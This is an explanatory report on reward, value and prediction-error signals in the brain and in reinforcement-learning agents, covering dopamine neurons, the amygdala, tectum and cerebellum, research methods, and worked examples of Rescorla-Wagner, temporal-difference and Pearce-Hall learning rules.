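# Reward signals in brains and in artificial agents: what the amygdala, tectum and cerebellum compute

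## Reward, value and error: the terms, the brain parts and the ways of studying them

Animals learn what to seek and what to avoid partly from signals in their brains that mark an outcome as good or bad, or as better or worse than expected. Engineers train many artificial agents in a similar way. A program acts, receives a number for the result, and adjusts itself to get higher numbers. Computer scientists call this reinforcement learning, and neuroscientists have adopted much of its vocabulary. Most research on reward signals in the brain concerns dopamine neurons, a small population of cells in the midbrain. But reward-related signals also appear in the amygdala, the superior colliculus and the cerebellum, which textbooks long associated with fear, turning towards things and movement, respectively.

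What do the amygdala, tectum and cerebellum each compute? Would an artificial agent with comparable mechanisms come to want the same things as an animal, or would it only learn as an animal does?

### Reward, value, prediction error and pleasure

When a thirsty rat hears a tone and gets a drop of juice a second later, the juice is the reward. *Reward prediction error in learning-related behaviors* defines a reward as any object, event or activity that promotes learning, induces approach, improves decisions or triggers positive emotion. For the rat to learn from the juice, some part of its brain has to respond to the juice as good, and that response has to change what the rat does next time. This response is the reward signal. It can also be negative, as when the rat gets a shock instead of juice.

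The reward signal follows a rule, the reward function, which determines which situations produce reward and how much. In animals, part of this rule must be innate (biologists also speak of primary reward or innate drives), because a newborn with no preferences would have nothing to learn from. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* sets out the neuroscientist Edmund Rolls's theory of motivation, in which genes specify certain rewards as goals for action. The rule also depends on the state of the body. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (Berridge, 2018) gives the example of foul-tasting seawater, which becomes rewarding to an animal short of sodium.

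Psychologists have disagreed about what counts as a reward. From about 1900 to the 1970s, many of them treated hunger and thirst as unpleasant drives, and reward as relief from them. Berridge holds the incentive view that largely replaced this one, in which thirst makes water more attractive and the animal is motivated more by the water than by ending its thirst. The dispute affects how one would write a reward function for a machine. A relief theorist would reward the agent for the drop in its deficit, whatever caused it, while an incentive theorist would reward it for drinking, by an amount that depends on the deficit.

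After a few dozen trials, the rat licks at the spout as soon as it hears the tone. The tone has acquired value, which is a learned estimate of the reward still to come. This value comes from the rat's experience and is not genetically specified, so a rat with a different history would ignore the tone.

*Reward and value coding by dopamine neurons in non-human primates* (Alikaya, Rack-Wildner and Stauffer, 2017) defines reward prediction error as the difference between received and predicted rewards. On the first trial the rat expects nothing, so the juice produces a positive error. Once the rat has learned to expect the juice, its arrival on schedule produces no error. The tone now produces a positive error, because it comes without warning and raises the rat's expectations. If the experimenter withholds the juice, a negative error occurs when the juice should have come. A learner can use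 these errors to correct its values with the equations of temporal-difference learning, the standard algorithm.

Pleasure is distinct from prediction error, since the rat may enjoy the hundredth drop as much as the first even though the error has gone. *What is to be Done?* applies this to dopamine neurons, which would respond alike to expected and unexpected rewards of equal worth if they encoded pleasure. Berridge divides reward itself into "liking", "wanting" and learning, a scheme that *Reconceptualizing anhedonia* traces to his work with Terry Robinson in the late 1980s and early 1990s. "Liking" is the immediate pleasure of the taste, and "wanting" is the rat's attraction to the juice and, after training, to the tone. Berridge uses quotation marks because he thinks both processes can occur without conscious feeling. Rolls's theory links "liking" and "wanting" more closely, because one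 genetic specification of a goal has to produce both the effort to obtain it and the emotion on getting it.

The table shows an idealised version of the case. It adds salience, which is how strongly an event draws attention, whether the event is good or bad.

| Moment | Reward | Value just afterwards | Prediction error | Pleasure | Salience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First trial: juice arrives | Yes | None yet | Positive | Yes | High |
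| After training: tone sounds | No | High | Positive | Perhaps a little | High |
| After training: juice arrives on time | Yes | Back to baseline | About zero | Yes | Moderate |
| After training: no juice comes | No | Back to baseline | Negative | No | High |
| A door slams | No | Unchanged | About zero | No | High |

Salience causes more trouble than any other term here because a surprising reward is also salient, so an experiment that uses only juice cannot separate reward from salience. Researchers therefore add something unpleasant, such as a puff of air to the face. A neuron that tracks value should respond in opposite directions to juice and the puff, while one that tracks salience should respond to both in the same direction. In *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk*, Schultz (2010) sorts the responses of dopamine neurons into reward, physical salience, risk and punishment. Berridge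 uses "incentive salience" differently, as a technical name for "wanting", which belongs to cues that predict reward.

Whether a machine would share an animal's goals depends heavily on its reward function. An engineer can copy the animal's calculation of values and errors exactly and attach any reward function to it. The same calculation would lead one agent to seek juice and another to seek points in a game.

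### The structures and their connections

The relevant dopamine neurons sit in the midbrain, the uppermost part of the brainstem, in two neighbouring regions, the ventral tegmental area and the substantia nigra. According to Alikaya and colleagues, they receive inputs from more than 30 brain areas and project widely to the frontal cortex and the basal ganglia, which are linked structures deep in the brain that help to select actions. On the standard account, short bursts and pauses in the firing of dopamine neurons broadcast a reward prediction error. The Transmitter's *Reconstructing dopamine’s link to reward* reports that the field is split over this account. Some researchers want to revise it, and others propose that dopamine signals salience or novelty, or that it prompts the animal to look back for the cause of something important.

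Most of that dopamine goes to the striatum, the large input structure of the basal ganglia, deep in each cerebral hemisphere. The striatum also receives input from nearly the whole cerebral cortex and from the thalamus, the main relay to the cortex. Its output passes through the rest of the basal ganglia to the thalamus and the brainstem. Textbooks describe its role as learning values and choosing actions. Its lower front part, the nucleus accumbens, appears especially often in research on motivation.

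The hypothalamus lies at the base of the brain, under the thalamus. Hormones and nerve signals from the body bring it information about nutrients, salt, water and temperature. It acts on the pituitary gland and the brainstem, and sends fibres to the dopamine neurons. Its textbook role is to keep the body's internal state stable, partly by driving the animal to eat, drink and mate. That makes it an obvious place to look for part of the innate reward function. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a mostly innate "steering subsystem", and places the hypothalamus in the latter.

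The human amygdala is a cluster of nuclei, or compact groups of neurons, on the inner side of each temporal lobe. Its basolateral part receives most of the incoming sensory information, as well as fibres from the ventral tegmental area. The basolateral part projects to the striatum, the frontal cortex and the amygdala's central nucleus. The central nucleus acts on the hypothalamus and on brainstem regions that control innate reactions such as freezing. Researchers have traditionally associated this circuit with fear, largely because of experiments in which an animal learns that a tone precedes a shock.

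Joseph LeDoux, whose work on rats did much to establish the label, has since withdrawn it. According to Berridge, LeDoux now reserves "fear" for a conscious feeling that a person can report, and describes the rat's circuitry in terms of threat detection and defence responses. Berridge objects that nobody has proof of what another adult human feels either, so demanding proof only for animals is a double standard. This report does not need to settle the dispute, because a neuron's response to a shock may affect what the animal learns from it whether or not the animal feels afraid.

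The superior colliculus sits on the roof of the midbrain, the tectum. In fish, amphibians, reptiles and birds, the corresponding structure is called the optic tectum. The upper layers receive input from the retina and the visual cortex. The deeper layers combine vision with hearing and touch, and also receive inhibitory fibres from the basal ganglia. Some outputs run down to the brainstem and the spinal cord in the neck, where they help turn the eyes and head. Others run up through the thalamus to the cortex and the amygdala. The textbook role of the superior colliculus is therefore orienting. When something moves at the edge of vision, the animal looks at it or flees.

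The cerebellum lies at the back of the head, beneath the cerebral hemispheres. Its main computing elements are the Purkinje cells, which have two kinds of input:

- Mossy fibres bring information from the cerebral cortex, the spinal cord and the organs of balance. It reaches the Purkinje cells by way of a vast number of tiny granule cells.
- Climbing fibres come from the inferior olive in the lower brainstem, and each adult Purkinje cell normally receives only one.

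Purkinje cells inhibit the deep cerebellar nuclei, which send the cerebellum's output to the thalamus and the brainstem. One of these nuclei, the dentate, also projects directly to the ventral tegmental area and the nucleus accumbens, according to *Cerebellar Time and Relative Time*.

*Classical conditioning drives learned reward prediction signals in climbing fibers* summarises the classical models, in which a climbing fibre signals that a movement has gone wrong. This is a supervised error, which specifies what each output should have been, whereas a reward signal conveys only how good the result was. Larry, Zur and Joshua (2024), in *Organization of reward and movement signals in the basal ganglia and cerebellum*, describe how this view led to a division of labour that assigned reward to the basal ganglia and the fine adjustment of movement to the cerebellum. They regard that division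 as open to challenge.

### What a recording can establish

A fine electrode detects a single neuron's spikes, the brief electrical pulses it uses to communicate, to within a millisecond. But Wei, Lin and colleagues (2020) point out in *A comparison of neuronal population dynamics measured with calcium imaging and electrophysiology* that electrodes sample few neurons, mostly the more active ones, and that it is hard to follow the same cells with them over the days in which an animal learns.

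Calcium imaging does better on both counts. Calcium enters a neuron when it fires, so researchers give neurons a protein that glows in response to calcium and film hundreds of them at once, often of one chosen type. The glow lags behind the spikes and blurs them. Wei and colleagues modelled the conversion from spikes to glow and found that it often hid the signals of neurons whose firing ramped down. This is a serious weakness in research on reward, because a negative prediction error may appear as a pause in firing. Siegle, Ledochowitsch and colleagues (2021), in *Reconciling functional differences in populations of neurons recorded with two-photon imaging*, conclude that neither method gives a complete and unbiased picture.

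In people, researchers mostly use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which covers the whole brain without surgery. It detects changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity by a few seconds, as *Spatiotemporal patterns of spontaneous brain activity* explains. The responses to a tone and a drop of juice one second apart therefore merge unless the experimenter varies the interval. Turner (2016), in *Uses, misuses, new uses and fundamental limitations of magnetic resonance imaging*, puts the usual raw resolution at about 3 millimetres. Many laboratories then smooth the data to 8 millimetres or more, which is wider than the superior colliculus. The strongest scanners now reach about half a millimetre. Turner adds that no scanner can show unambiguously whether a stronger signal comes from a region that is exciting its targets or inhibiting them.

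All these methods share a limit that matters more than any of their separate faults: a signal found in a structure need not be computed there, and need not be used there. Suppose that a neuron in the rat's amygdala fires when juice comes as a surprise. The amygdala may have compared the juice with the expectation. Or the comparison may have taken place elsewhere and reached the amygdala ready-made, perhaps from the dopamine neurons that project to it. The neuron may have responded to the licking, which also changes when juice is unexpected. (This last possibility is a constant worry in the superior colliculus and the cerebellum, since both help to control movement.)

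Researchers on other topics have met the same difficulty. *Neural circuit models for evidence accumulation through choice-selective sequences* concerns the running tally of evidence that an animal keeps before a decision. Correlations cannot separate the neurons that compute this tally from those that read out a tally made elsewhere. *Cortical Mechanisms of Multisensory Linear Self-motion Perception* notes that later areas may never decode a signal that is plainly present, and that a correlation with the animal's choices may reflect feedback from higher areas. The same problem arises with value signals, which *Importance of prefrontal meta control in human-like reinforcement learning* lists in the amygdala, the striatum and at least four regions of cortex. It is unlikely that each of these areas computes value from scratch.

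The case for local computation would be stronger if a structure's inputs were shown to carry the reward and the expectation separately, and its output to carry the difference between them. Showing that the brain uses this signal requires experiments that interfere with it.

### What an intervention adds

Silencing a brain structure tests whether it is necessary for a behaviour, and activating it tests whether its activity is sufficient to produce that behaviour. *Advancements in the Quest to Map, Monitor, and Manipulate Neural Circuitry* gives this rule and notes that redundant circuits can make a structure sufficient without being necessary.

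The oldest way to silence a brain structure is to destroy it. A lesion certainly removes the tissue, but it can also cut fibres that merely pass through and cause connected regions to degenerate, as Slonina, Poole and Bizley (2022) explain in *What can we learn from inactivation studies?* The animal may also recover by relying on other pathways. Drugs such as muscimol, which switches neurons off by activating their receptors for an inhibitory transmitter, wear off within hours or days, but they spread, and the experimenter has limited control over how far. In optogenetics, a virus or genetic modification makes neurons sensitive to light, which can then switch them on or off. This works within milliseconds and can target one cell type or one pathway. However, the light and the light-sensitive protein may reach only part of a structure, and the spared part may be enough to sustain the behaviour.

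Even a clean deficit needs interpretation. Slonina and colleagues ask whether the animal has lost the processing that a region does or only its role as a relay. In *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits with reversible neural activity*, Quintana, Bounds and colleagues (2025) draw a related distinction between instructive regions, which supply information that the task requires, and permissive regions, which only keep another region in working order, for instance through steady background excitation. Sudden loss of a permissive region can ruin a behaviour even though the region contributed no information to it.

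Quintana and colleagues propose a three-stage test. They silence the region briefly on scattered trials, then throughout every session until the animal recovers, then briefly again. If the deficit does not return in the last stage, the region was probably permissive, and the rest of the brain has adjusted to its absence. If the deficit returns, the animal has gone back to relying on the region, which suggests an instructive role. Few experiments are this thorough. *Advantages, Pitfalls, and Developments of All Optical Interrogation Strategies of Microcircuits* gives a more general reason for caution: any manipulation can shift the whole brain into a new state, for example by changing attention, so the lost behaviour may have little to do with the targeted circuit.

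Slonina and colleagues consider natural patterns of activity critical to experiments that stimulate neurons, but a pulse of light or current that makes thousands of cells fire together is rarely natural. If a rat presses a lever to switch on some of its own neurons, their activity reinforces pressing. To learn whether the same neurons do anything similar when the rat drinks juice, researchers need to record from them with an electrode.

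## Theory: how prediction errors are calculated and what they can teach

To recognise a prediction error in a recording, a researcher has to know when it should occur and how large it should be. The psychologists Rescorla and Wagner (1972) gave a formula for its size in *A theory of Pavlovian conditioning*, long before anyone applied it to dopamine neurons. In Pavlovian experiments, an outcome follows a cue whatever the animal does, as when Pavlov's dogs heard a bell and then got food. Siegel and Allan (1996), in *The widespread influence of the Rescorla-Wagner model*, describe the formula's use in social psychology, category learning and research on colour aftereffects.

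### The Rescorla-Wagner rule

Daw and Tobler (2014), in *Value Learning through Reinforcement*, write the rule in two steps:

δ = r − V

new V = V + αδ

Here r is the reward on this trial and V is the reward the animal predicted from the cue. The difference, δ (delta), is the prediction error. The learning rate α (alpha) lies between 0 and 1 and sets the fraction of the error that the animal corrects on each trial. With an α of 0.5 and a reward of 1 on every trial, V climbs from 0 to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, and the error halves each time.

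Rearranging the second step gives new V = (1 − α)V + αr, a weighted average of the old prediction and the latest reward. The prediction is therefore a running average of past rewards in which older rewards count for less. If juice follows the tone on a random half of trials, V keeps fluctuating around 0.5 because every trial produces a positive or negative error.

Rescorla and Wagner's main addition to earlier theories was that the animal adds up the predictions from all the cues present and compares the outcome with the total. Navarro's *RW1972* sets out their notation. This summing explains blocking, an effect Leon Kamin described in 1969. A dog first learns that a bell predicts food. The experimenter then presents a light together with the bell, and food follows as before. When tested with the light alone, the dog salivates less than a dog that had no earlier training with the bell. In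 the theory, the bell already predicts all the food, so the error is zero and the light gains no predictive strength, although food follows it every time. Daw and Tobler caution that other explanations of blocking exist.

The rule fails on second-order conditioning, in which animals can learn to salivate to a click that is paired with the bell but not with food. Suppose that the bell has a value of 0.5 when the experimenter first pairs it with the click. The reward is 0, the total prediction is 0.5 and the error is −0.5. With an α of 0.5, the rule gives the click a value of −0.25, which would make it a sign of bad news. The rule goes wrong because it treats the whole trial as one event, so it doesn't count the sound of the bell as good news in itself.

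### From trials to moments

Temporal-difference learning, which Richard Sutton formalised in 1988, divides the trial into moments, and V becomes the value of a moment, covering all the reward still to come. If the estimates are right, the value of one moment should equal, on average, the reward received there plus the value of the next moment. Any mismatch is the temporal-difference (TD) error:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

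new V(now) = V(now) + αδ

V(now) is the value of the moment the learner is leaving, V(next) is the value of the moment it is entering, and r is the reward it receives on the way. The discount factor γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. Jensen (2023), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience*, gives three interpretations of γ. The learner may care more about the near future, there may be a fixed chance at each step that the situation ends before the reward comes, or γ may only be a way to make learning less noisy. The third interpretation would fit engineers' habit of training agents with discounting and then scoring them without it.

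In the equation, V(next) estimates all the rewards that have not yet arrived, so the learner can correct itself at every step without waiting for the end. The estimate is poor early in training. Arthur Samuel used this way of learning in a checkers program in 1959, according to *Reinforcement Learning and its Connections with Neuroscience and Psychology* (2020).

In this example, each trial has a cue, a delay and then a reward of 1, except trial 4, when the experimenter withholds the reward. All values start at 0, with α = 0.5 and γ = 1. The cue comes at unpredictable times, so the period before it keeps a value of 0.

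| Trial | Error when the cue appears | Error when the delay begins | Error when the reward is due | V(cue) after the trial | V(delay) after the trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| 4 (no reward) | 0.5 | 0.375 | −0.875 | 0.6875 | 0.4375 |

On trial 1 only the reward is unexpected. The error is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and half of it is added to the value of the delay. On trial 2 the learner moves from a cue worth 0 to a delay worth 0.5. This produces an error of 0.5 before the reward arrives and raises the cue's value to 0.25. The reward then produces an error of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. On trial 3 the cue already has a value, and its arrival produces an error of 0.25 because nothing predicted it. The error at the reward has fallen to 0.25.

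The errors on each rewarded trial add up to exactly 1, the size of the reward, because each learned value enters the sum once with a plus sign, as V(next), and once with a minus sign, as V(now), and so cancels. Learning therefore cannot remove the error that an unannounced reward creates, but can only shift it to earlier moments. The shift stops at the cue because nothing predicts the cue. If a light reliably came before the cue, the error would move to the light.

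On trial 4 the learner expects 0.875 and gets nothing, so the error is −0.875 at the moment the reward was due. To produce an error at that moment, the learner must keep track of time, because no external event marks the missing reward. The negative error then spreads backwards too. On trial 5 the delay is worth less than the cue that leads to it, so the error when the delay begins is 0.4375 − 0.6875 = −0.25.

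This rule also predicts second-order conditioning correctly. If training stops after trial 3, when the cue is worth 0.5, and a click is then played before the cue, the step from click to cue produces an error of 0.5. The click acquires a value of 0.25 even if no reward follows, whereas the Rescorla-Wagner rule gave it a value of −0.25.

Because the error moves back step by step from reward to cue, errors should appear in the middle of the delay partway through training. Their absence would not refute the theory, though, because Jensen mentions variants with eligibility traces, which are fading records of recent moments that let one error correct the predictions for several moments at once. With long traces, the error can jump from reward to cue with little error in between.

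Other variants change what the learner predicts. In distributional coding, neurons differ in how optimistically they predict the same reward. In ANCCR, a rival theory, the learner looks back from a reward to find its causes. The predicted quantity doesn't have to be reward. In *The "long-term predictor", and TD learning*, for example, Steven Byrnes applies a similar scheme to the release of digestive enzymes.

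### Actor and critic

A learner that estimates values well must still choose actions. In an actor-critic system, the critic learns the values and calculates the TD error, and the actor learns which action to take in each situation. *Computational models of learning and synaptic plasticity* (2024) explains that the actor learns from the critic's error rather than from the raw reward.

A rat's critic might value a maze junction at 0.4, the left-hand corridor at 0.9 and the right-hand corridor at 0.1. The food is beyond the corridors, so neither turn is rewarded immediately. With γ at 1, a left turn produces an error of 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, which makes the actor more likely to turn left next time. A right turn produces an error of 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3, which makes a right turn less likely. The actor would have learned nothing from the raw reward, which is 0 for both turns. The critic thus helps to solve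 the problem of temporal credit assignment, which is working out which of many earlier actions deserves credit for a late reward.

The drawback is that the actor depends on the critic's accuracy. If the critic overestimates the value of the left-hand corridor, the rat will keep turning left until the estimate is corrected, regardless of how much food is there.

The critic's values also depend on the actor. Jensen simulates an agent on a grid with a cliff along one edge. The agent loses 100 points for walking off the cliff, gains 50 for reaching the goal, and loses 1 for any other step. When the agent moves at random, squares beside the cliff have low values even close to the goal, because the agent often falls off. When it follows the best route, the same squares have high values. A neuron that tracks value may therefore change its firing because the animal has become more skilful, even if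 nothing else in the experiment has changed.

Some learners have no separate actor. In Q-learning, the learner estimates the value of each action in each situation and usually picks the action with the highest value, but sometimes chooses at random to keep exploring. The equations differ only slightly from those above, so it is hard to tell from behaviour alone which scheme a learner is using.

Neuroscientists often compare the TD error to dopamine and the learning sites to the striatum. Daw and Tobler note that a macaque has about 31 million neurons in the striatum but only about 100,000 dopamine neurons, each with some 500,000 release sites. So few cells with such widely branching fibres are well suited to broadcasting a single number. But the same broadcast could have different effects in different places, because the receptors and the other inputs vary.

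### Surprise as a control on learning

In the equations so far, the learning rate α is constant, and the sign of the error determines whether a prediction rises or falls. Pearce and Hall (1980), in *A Model for Pavlovian Learning*, proposed that the learning rate depends on how surprising recent outcomes have been. Surprise means the absolute size of the error, so an unexpected shock and the unexpected absence of a shock both count as surprising.

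In an experiment by Dickinson, Hall and Mackintosh, rats learned that one stimulus predicted two shocks, eight seconds apart. The experimenters then added a second stimulus. Rats that still received both shocks learned nothing about the new stimulus, as blocking would suggest. Rats that received only the first shock learned to fear the new stimulus. This conflicts with the Rescorla-Wagner rule, under which a new cue should not gain strength when the outcome is weaker than predicted.

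Another experiment, by Mackintosh, Bygrave and Picton, showed when surprise affects learning. Rats learned that a light predicted a shock, and then received the light and a tone together, followed by the shock. On the first of these trials, some rats received an unexpected extra shock ten seconds after the usual one. The extra shock did not affect what they learned about the tone on that trial, but they learned more about it on the next.

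Pearce and Hall therefore let one trial set the learning rate for the next:

α on this trial = |λ − V| on the previous trial

change in V = S × α × λ

The symbol λ (lambda) is the strength of the outcome, V is the total prediction from all the cues present, and S depends on the intensity of the cue. The vertical bars mean that any minus sign is dropped. In the worked example, the learner expected 0.875 on trial 4. If the reward had come, a Pearce-Hall learner would have had a rate of 0.125 on trial 5. The reward was missing, so the rate would be 0.875 instead, seven times as high.

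Once a tone reliably predicts a weak shock, the model's learning rate for the tone should fall close to zero, and rats should be slow to learn that it now predicts a strong one. Hall and Pearce had already found this. More surprisingly, the model also predicts that a few trials with the tone and no shock should raise the rate again, so that rats then learn about the strong shock faster. Hall and Pearce tested this with two such trials, and the rats then learned about the strong shock as fast as rats that had never heard the tone.

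Nicholas Mackintosh had proposed nearly the reverse, that animals pay more attention to cues that predict well. *Signed and unsigned reward prediction errors dynamically enhance learning and memory* still treats the two models as rivals. The slow learning about the strong shock is evidence against Mackintosh's model, since the tone was the best predictor the rats had. However, Pearce and Hall's equations imply that one or two presentations of a cue without any outcome should make it almost impossible to learn about, but real animals lose interest far more slowly.

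The model originally used surprise instead of the signed error to explain how a cue gains strength. Learning stops because the cue can no longer form new associations, while the shock remains as effective as ever. More recent accounts tend to use both. In *Dopamine, Prediction Error and Beyond*, the unsigned error controls how fast the animal learns, and the signed error indicates whether things went better or worse than expected. A brain that worked this way would need two signals, perhaps in different places, and an electrode might record either one.

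### The cerebellum as a supervised learner

While psychologists were working out these rules, David Marr (1969), Masao Ito (1970) and James Albus (1971) proposed theories of learning in the cerebellum. They started from its wiring, in which each Purkinje cell receives one climbing fibre and an enormous number of parallel fibres, the axons of granule cells. In all three theories, the climbing fibre changes the strength of the parallel-fibre synapses. These synapses outnumber all other modifiable synapses in the human cerebellum by about 50 to 1, according to Kawato, Ohmae and colleagues in *50 years since the Marr, Ito, and Albus models of the cerebellum*.

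Marr thought that synapses would strengthen when the parallel fibre and the climbing fibre were active together, but Albus and Ito thought that they would weaken. Ito's experiments in the early 1980s supported the prediction of weakening. Researchers later found that synapses strengthen when the parallel fibre is active without the climbing fibre.

Weakening sounds like an odd way to learn a movement, but Purkinje cells inhibit their targets. Consider an animal that sees a light shortly before a puff of air hits its eye:

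1. The light activates a certain set of parallel fibres.
2. The puff activates the climbing fibre, typically about a tenth of a second after the parallel fibres.
3. The synapses that were active just before the puff weaken.
4. After many repetitions, the light excites the Purkinje cell less, so the cell fires less.
5. The deep nucleus, released from inhibition, drives the eyelid shut before the puff arrives.

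The corresponding equation, simplified from the one that Kawato and colleagues derive, is:

change in w = −η × (C − C₀) × x

Here w is the strength of one parallel-fibre synapse, and x is the activity of that fibre. C is the firing rate of the climbing fibre, C₀ is its usual rate of about one spike per second, and η (eta) is a small positive learning rate. Kawato and colleagues show that if C − C₀ equals the error in the cell's output, this rule changes synaptic strengths in the direction that reduces the squared error fastest. Synapses whose fibres were silent (x = 0) do not change.

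This is formally very close to Rescorla and Wagner's rule, in which the strength of each cue present changes in proportion to a shared error. Their error refers to an amount of reward, whereas here it refers to a fault in a particular output, such as an eyelid that closed too late.

An error signal of this kind can correct a movement only if the wiring after the Purkinje cell matches it. A climbing fibre that signals that the eye is drifting left has to reach Purkinje cells whose output can move the eye right, and the sign of their effect has to be correct. According to Kawato and colleagues, researchers have traced such a match in detail for several kinds of eye movement, but doing the same for most other movements is still technically demanding.

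The brain also has to know what the right output was. In blinking this is easy, because the puff triggers a reflex blink, which is the right output. *Prediction signals in the cerebellum* discusses harder tasks, which have no fixed link between a stimulus and the right movement. For example, when a mouse must learn to release a lever at a flash of light, no reflex produces that movement. To correct every wrong movement, a teacher would need a complete list of possible mistakes.

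In 1999 Kenji Doya proposed that the cerebellum uses supervised learning, the basal ganglia reinforcement learning and the cerebral cortex unsupervised learning (finding patterns without a teacher). Kawato and colleagues accept that the small circuit around a Purkinje cell uses supervised learning, but think that all three structures take part in reinforcement learning. The two positions are compatible, since a circuit that learns from detailed corrections can be part of a larger system that learns from reward.

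### Why a reward cannot replace a correction

Suppose a learner with three outputs produces (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) when the right answer is (1, 0, 0). The supervised error is the right answer minus the output, (0.8, −0.5, −0.3). It shows how much to change each output, which here means raising the first by 0.8 and lowering the second by 0.5 and the third by 0.3.

A reward is a single number, here minus the sum of the squared errors, so a perfect answer scores 0. The learner scores −(0.64 + 0.25 + 0.09) = −0.98. An output of (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) would also score −0.98 but needs different corrections, so the learner cannot tell from the score alone which corrections to make.

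Subtracting an expected score does not solve this problem. If the learner expected −1.2, its prediction error is +0.22. The attempt went better than expected, but the learner still can't tell which output to change, so it has to experiment. Raising the first output to 0.3 improves the score to −0.83, while raising the second to 0.6 worsens it to −1.09. Experimenting like this is only a small nuisance with three outputs, but it is very slow with thousands of muscle fibres or synapses.

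Reward has the compensating advantage that nobody needs to know the right answer. A judge who cannot swim can still tell which of two swimmers finished first. Likewise, an animal with an innate taste for sugar can learn movements that neither its genes nor its reflexes specify.

Separate climbing fibres reach separate Purkinje cells, so they could deliver different corrections to different cells, which a dopamine broadcast could not do. The wiring does not prove that they do, because thousands of climbing fibres could all carry the same number.

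### How to tell the signals apart

The table gives the idealised response that each kind of signal should produce in a trained animal. "Salience" here means physical salience, such as loudness or brightness, because surprise has its own row. The supervised error is for blinking.

| Signal | Cue that predicts reward | Unexpected reward | Fully expected reward | Expected reward missing | Unexpected air puff |
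|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | Rises and stays up | No change | Returns to baseline | Returns to baseline | No change |
| Signed error | Brief rise | Rise | None | Dip | Dip |
| Unsigned surprise | Brief rise | Rise | None | Rise | Rise |
| Salience | Depends on the cue's intensity | Rise | Rise | None | Rise |
| Supervised error | None | None | None | None | Rise if the eye was open |

Omitting an expected reward is the most informative test, because signed error falls, surprise rises and physical salience does not change. It is also the hardest to carry out, because the neurons fire slowly even before the dip. Between events, dopamine neurons fire at roughly 0.1 to 7 spikes per second and climbing fibres at about one. A climbing fibre that fell silent for a fifth of a second would lose, on average, one spike in every five trials, so a researcher needs many trials to see the dip. Daw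 and Tobler note that in dopamine neurons, the length of the pause in firing is a better guide to the size of a negative error than the depth of the pause.

Varying the probability of reward gives a more precise test. If a cue predicts a reward of size 1 with probability p, then after training the signed error should be p at the cue, 1 − p when the reward comes and −p when it does not. If the reward follows the cue three times in four, these errors are 0.75, 0.25 and −0.75. Surprise at the outcome is the absolute value of the error, so it is 0.25 when the reward comes and 0.75 when it does not.

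Averaging rewarded and unrewarded trials together can make this test misleading. The signed errors at the outcome should average to zero, while the average surprise is 2p(1 − p), where p is the probability of reward, and is greatest when p is 0.5. But a neuron with a low resting rate cannot decrease its firing as much as it can increase it. Its signed errors then don't cancel, and the remainder is also greatest when p is 0.5, so the neuron can be mistaken for one that signals surprise. Analysing rewarded and unrewarded trials separately avoids this problem.

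Grohn, Schüffelgen and colleagues (2020), in *Multiple systems in macaques for tracking prediction errors*, found distinct mechanisms for reward errors and for other kinds of surprise. They gave six monkeys either one or three drops of juice on most trials, so the monkeys came to expect two on average. One drop was then an error of −1 and three drops an error of +1, with the same unsigned size. Two drops would produce no reward error but would still be unusual.

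To test for a supervised error, researchers need a different experiment, in which they compare good and bad movements that lead to the same outcome. The signal should depend on the mistake in the movement and differ between cells that control different movements, whereas a broadcast reward error should be much the same everywhere.

The air puff, the favourite stimulus in cerebellar research, is poorly suited to this comparison because it is unpleasant and salient and also shows that the eye should have been shut. *Cerebellar control of fear learning via the cerebellar nuclei* classes the response to it as a sensory prediction error, meaning that the animal felt something other than what it expected, and separates this from an error about how good or bad the outcome was. A climbing fibre that fires at an unexpected puff could be signalling either error. One way to tell them apart is to compare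 expected and unexpected puffs. On trials when the eye stays open, a purely supervised error should be equally large for both, while a TD error should be smaller for expected puffs. Another way is to replace the puff with juice. If a climbing fibre fires at a cue for juice when the animal has made no mistake, a motor error cannot explain the firing, although the researcher still has to rule out licking as the cause.

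## Dopamine neurons: tests of the prediction-error theory

Researchers have tested the prediction-error theory more often on dopamine neurons than on any other cells, so these neurons are the standard for judging the amygdala, the tectum and the cerebellum. Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague published the best-known recordings, from monkeys, in 1997. The Transmitter describes how a monkey saw a light and then received a bit of apple or juice. At first its dopamine neurons did not respond to the light and fired a burst at the reward. After training, the burst came at the light instead, and if the reward did not arrive, firing dipped below its resting rate.

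All three responses match the TD error. Other laboratories later found the same pattern in rodents, and some have measured dopamine in people during brain surgery.

Later experiments tested the size and timing of the signal. Naoshige Uchida, whose Harvard laboratory has done much of this work, describes two of them in The Transmitter's *Does a new theory of dopamine replace the classic model?* If a reward follows one cue 10 per cent of the time and another cue 90 per cent, omitting the reward after the second cue causes the larger dip in dopamine, as TD learning predicts. In the other experiment, Uchida's group put mice in virtual reality and teleported them closer to a reward or further from it. Dopamine in the nucleus accumbens rose briefly after a forward jump and fell briefly after a backward one. A pure value signal would have stayed up after the forward jump, because the mouse was still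 closer to its reward.

Dopamine responses fit the theory less neatly outside simple tasks. In 2019 Ben Engelhard, Nathaniel Daw, Ilana Witten and colleagues recorded dopamine neurons in mice navigating a virtual maze. Some cells responded to sights, others to movements or to the mental demands of the task. Daw and Witten have since proposed that each neuron receives only part of the brain's information and calculates an error from that part, so that only the whole population carries the full error. Joshua Dudman, a critic of the standard theory, told The Transmitter that their model fits the data qualitatively but not quantitatively. If the model is right, varied responses in the amygdala or cerebellum would not rule out a prediction error there either.

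### How the brain may calculate the error

Computing a TD error requires a subtraction, and for a long time nobody knew where in the brain it took place. Natural rewards make this hard to study because they set off learning in many regions at once. Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025), in *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, a preprint from Uchida's laboratory, replaced the reward with optogenetic stimulation of dopamine fibres in the lateral nucleus accumbens. They adjusted the light for each mouse to imitate the dopamine response to a drop of water. Mice smelled one odour for a second, and stimulation followed half a second later on three trials in four. A different odour never preceded stimulation.

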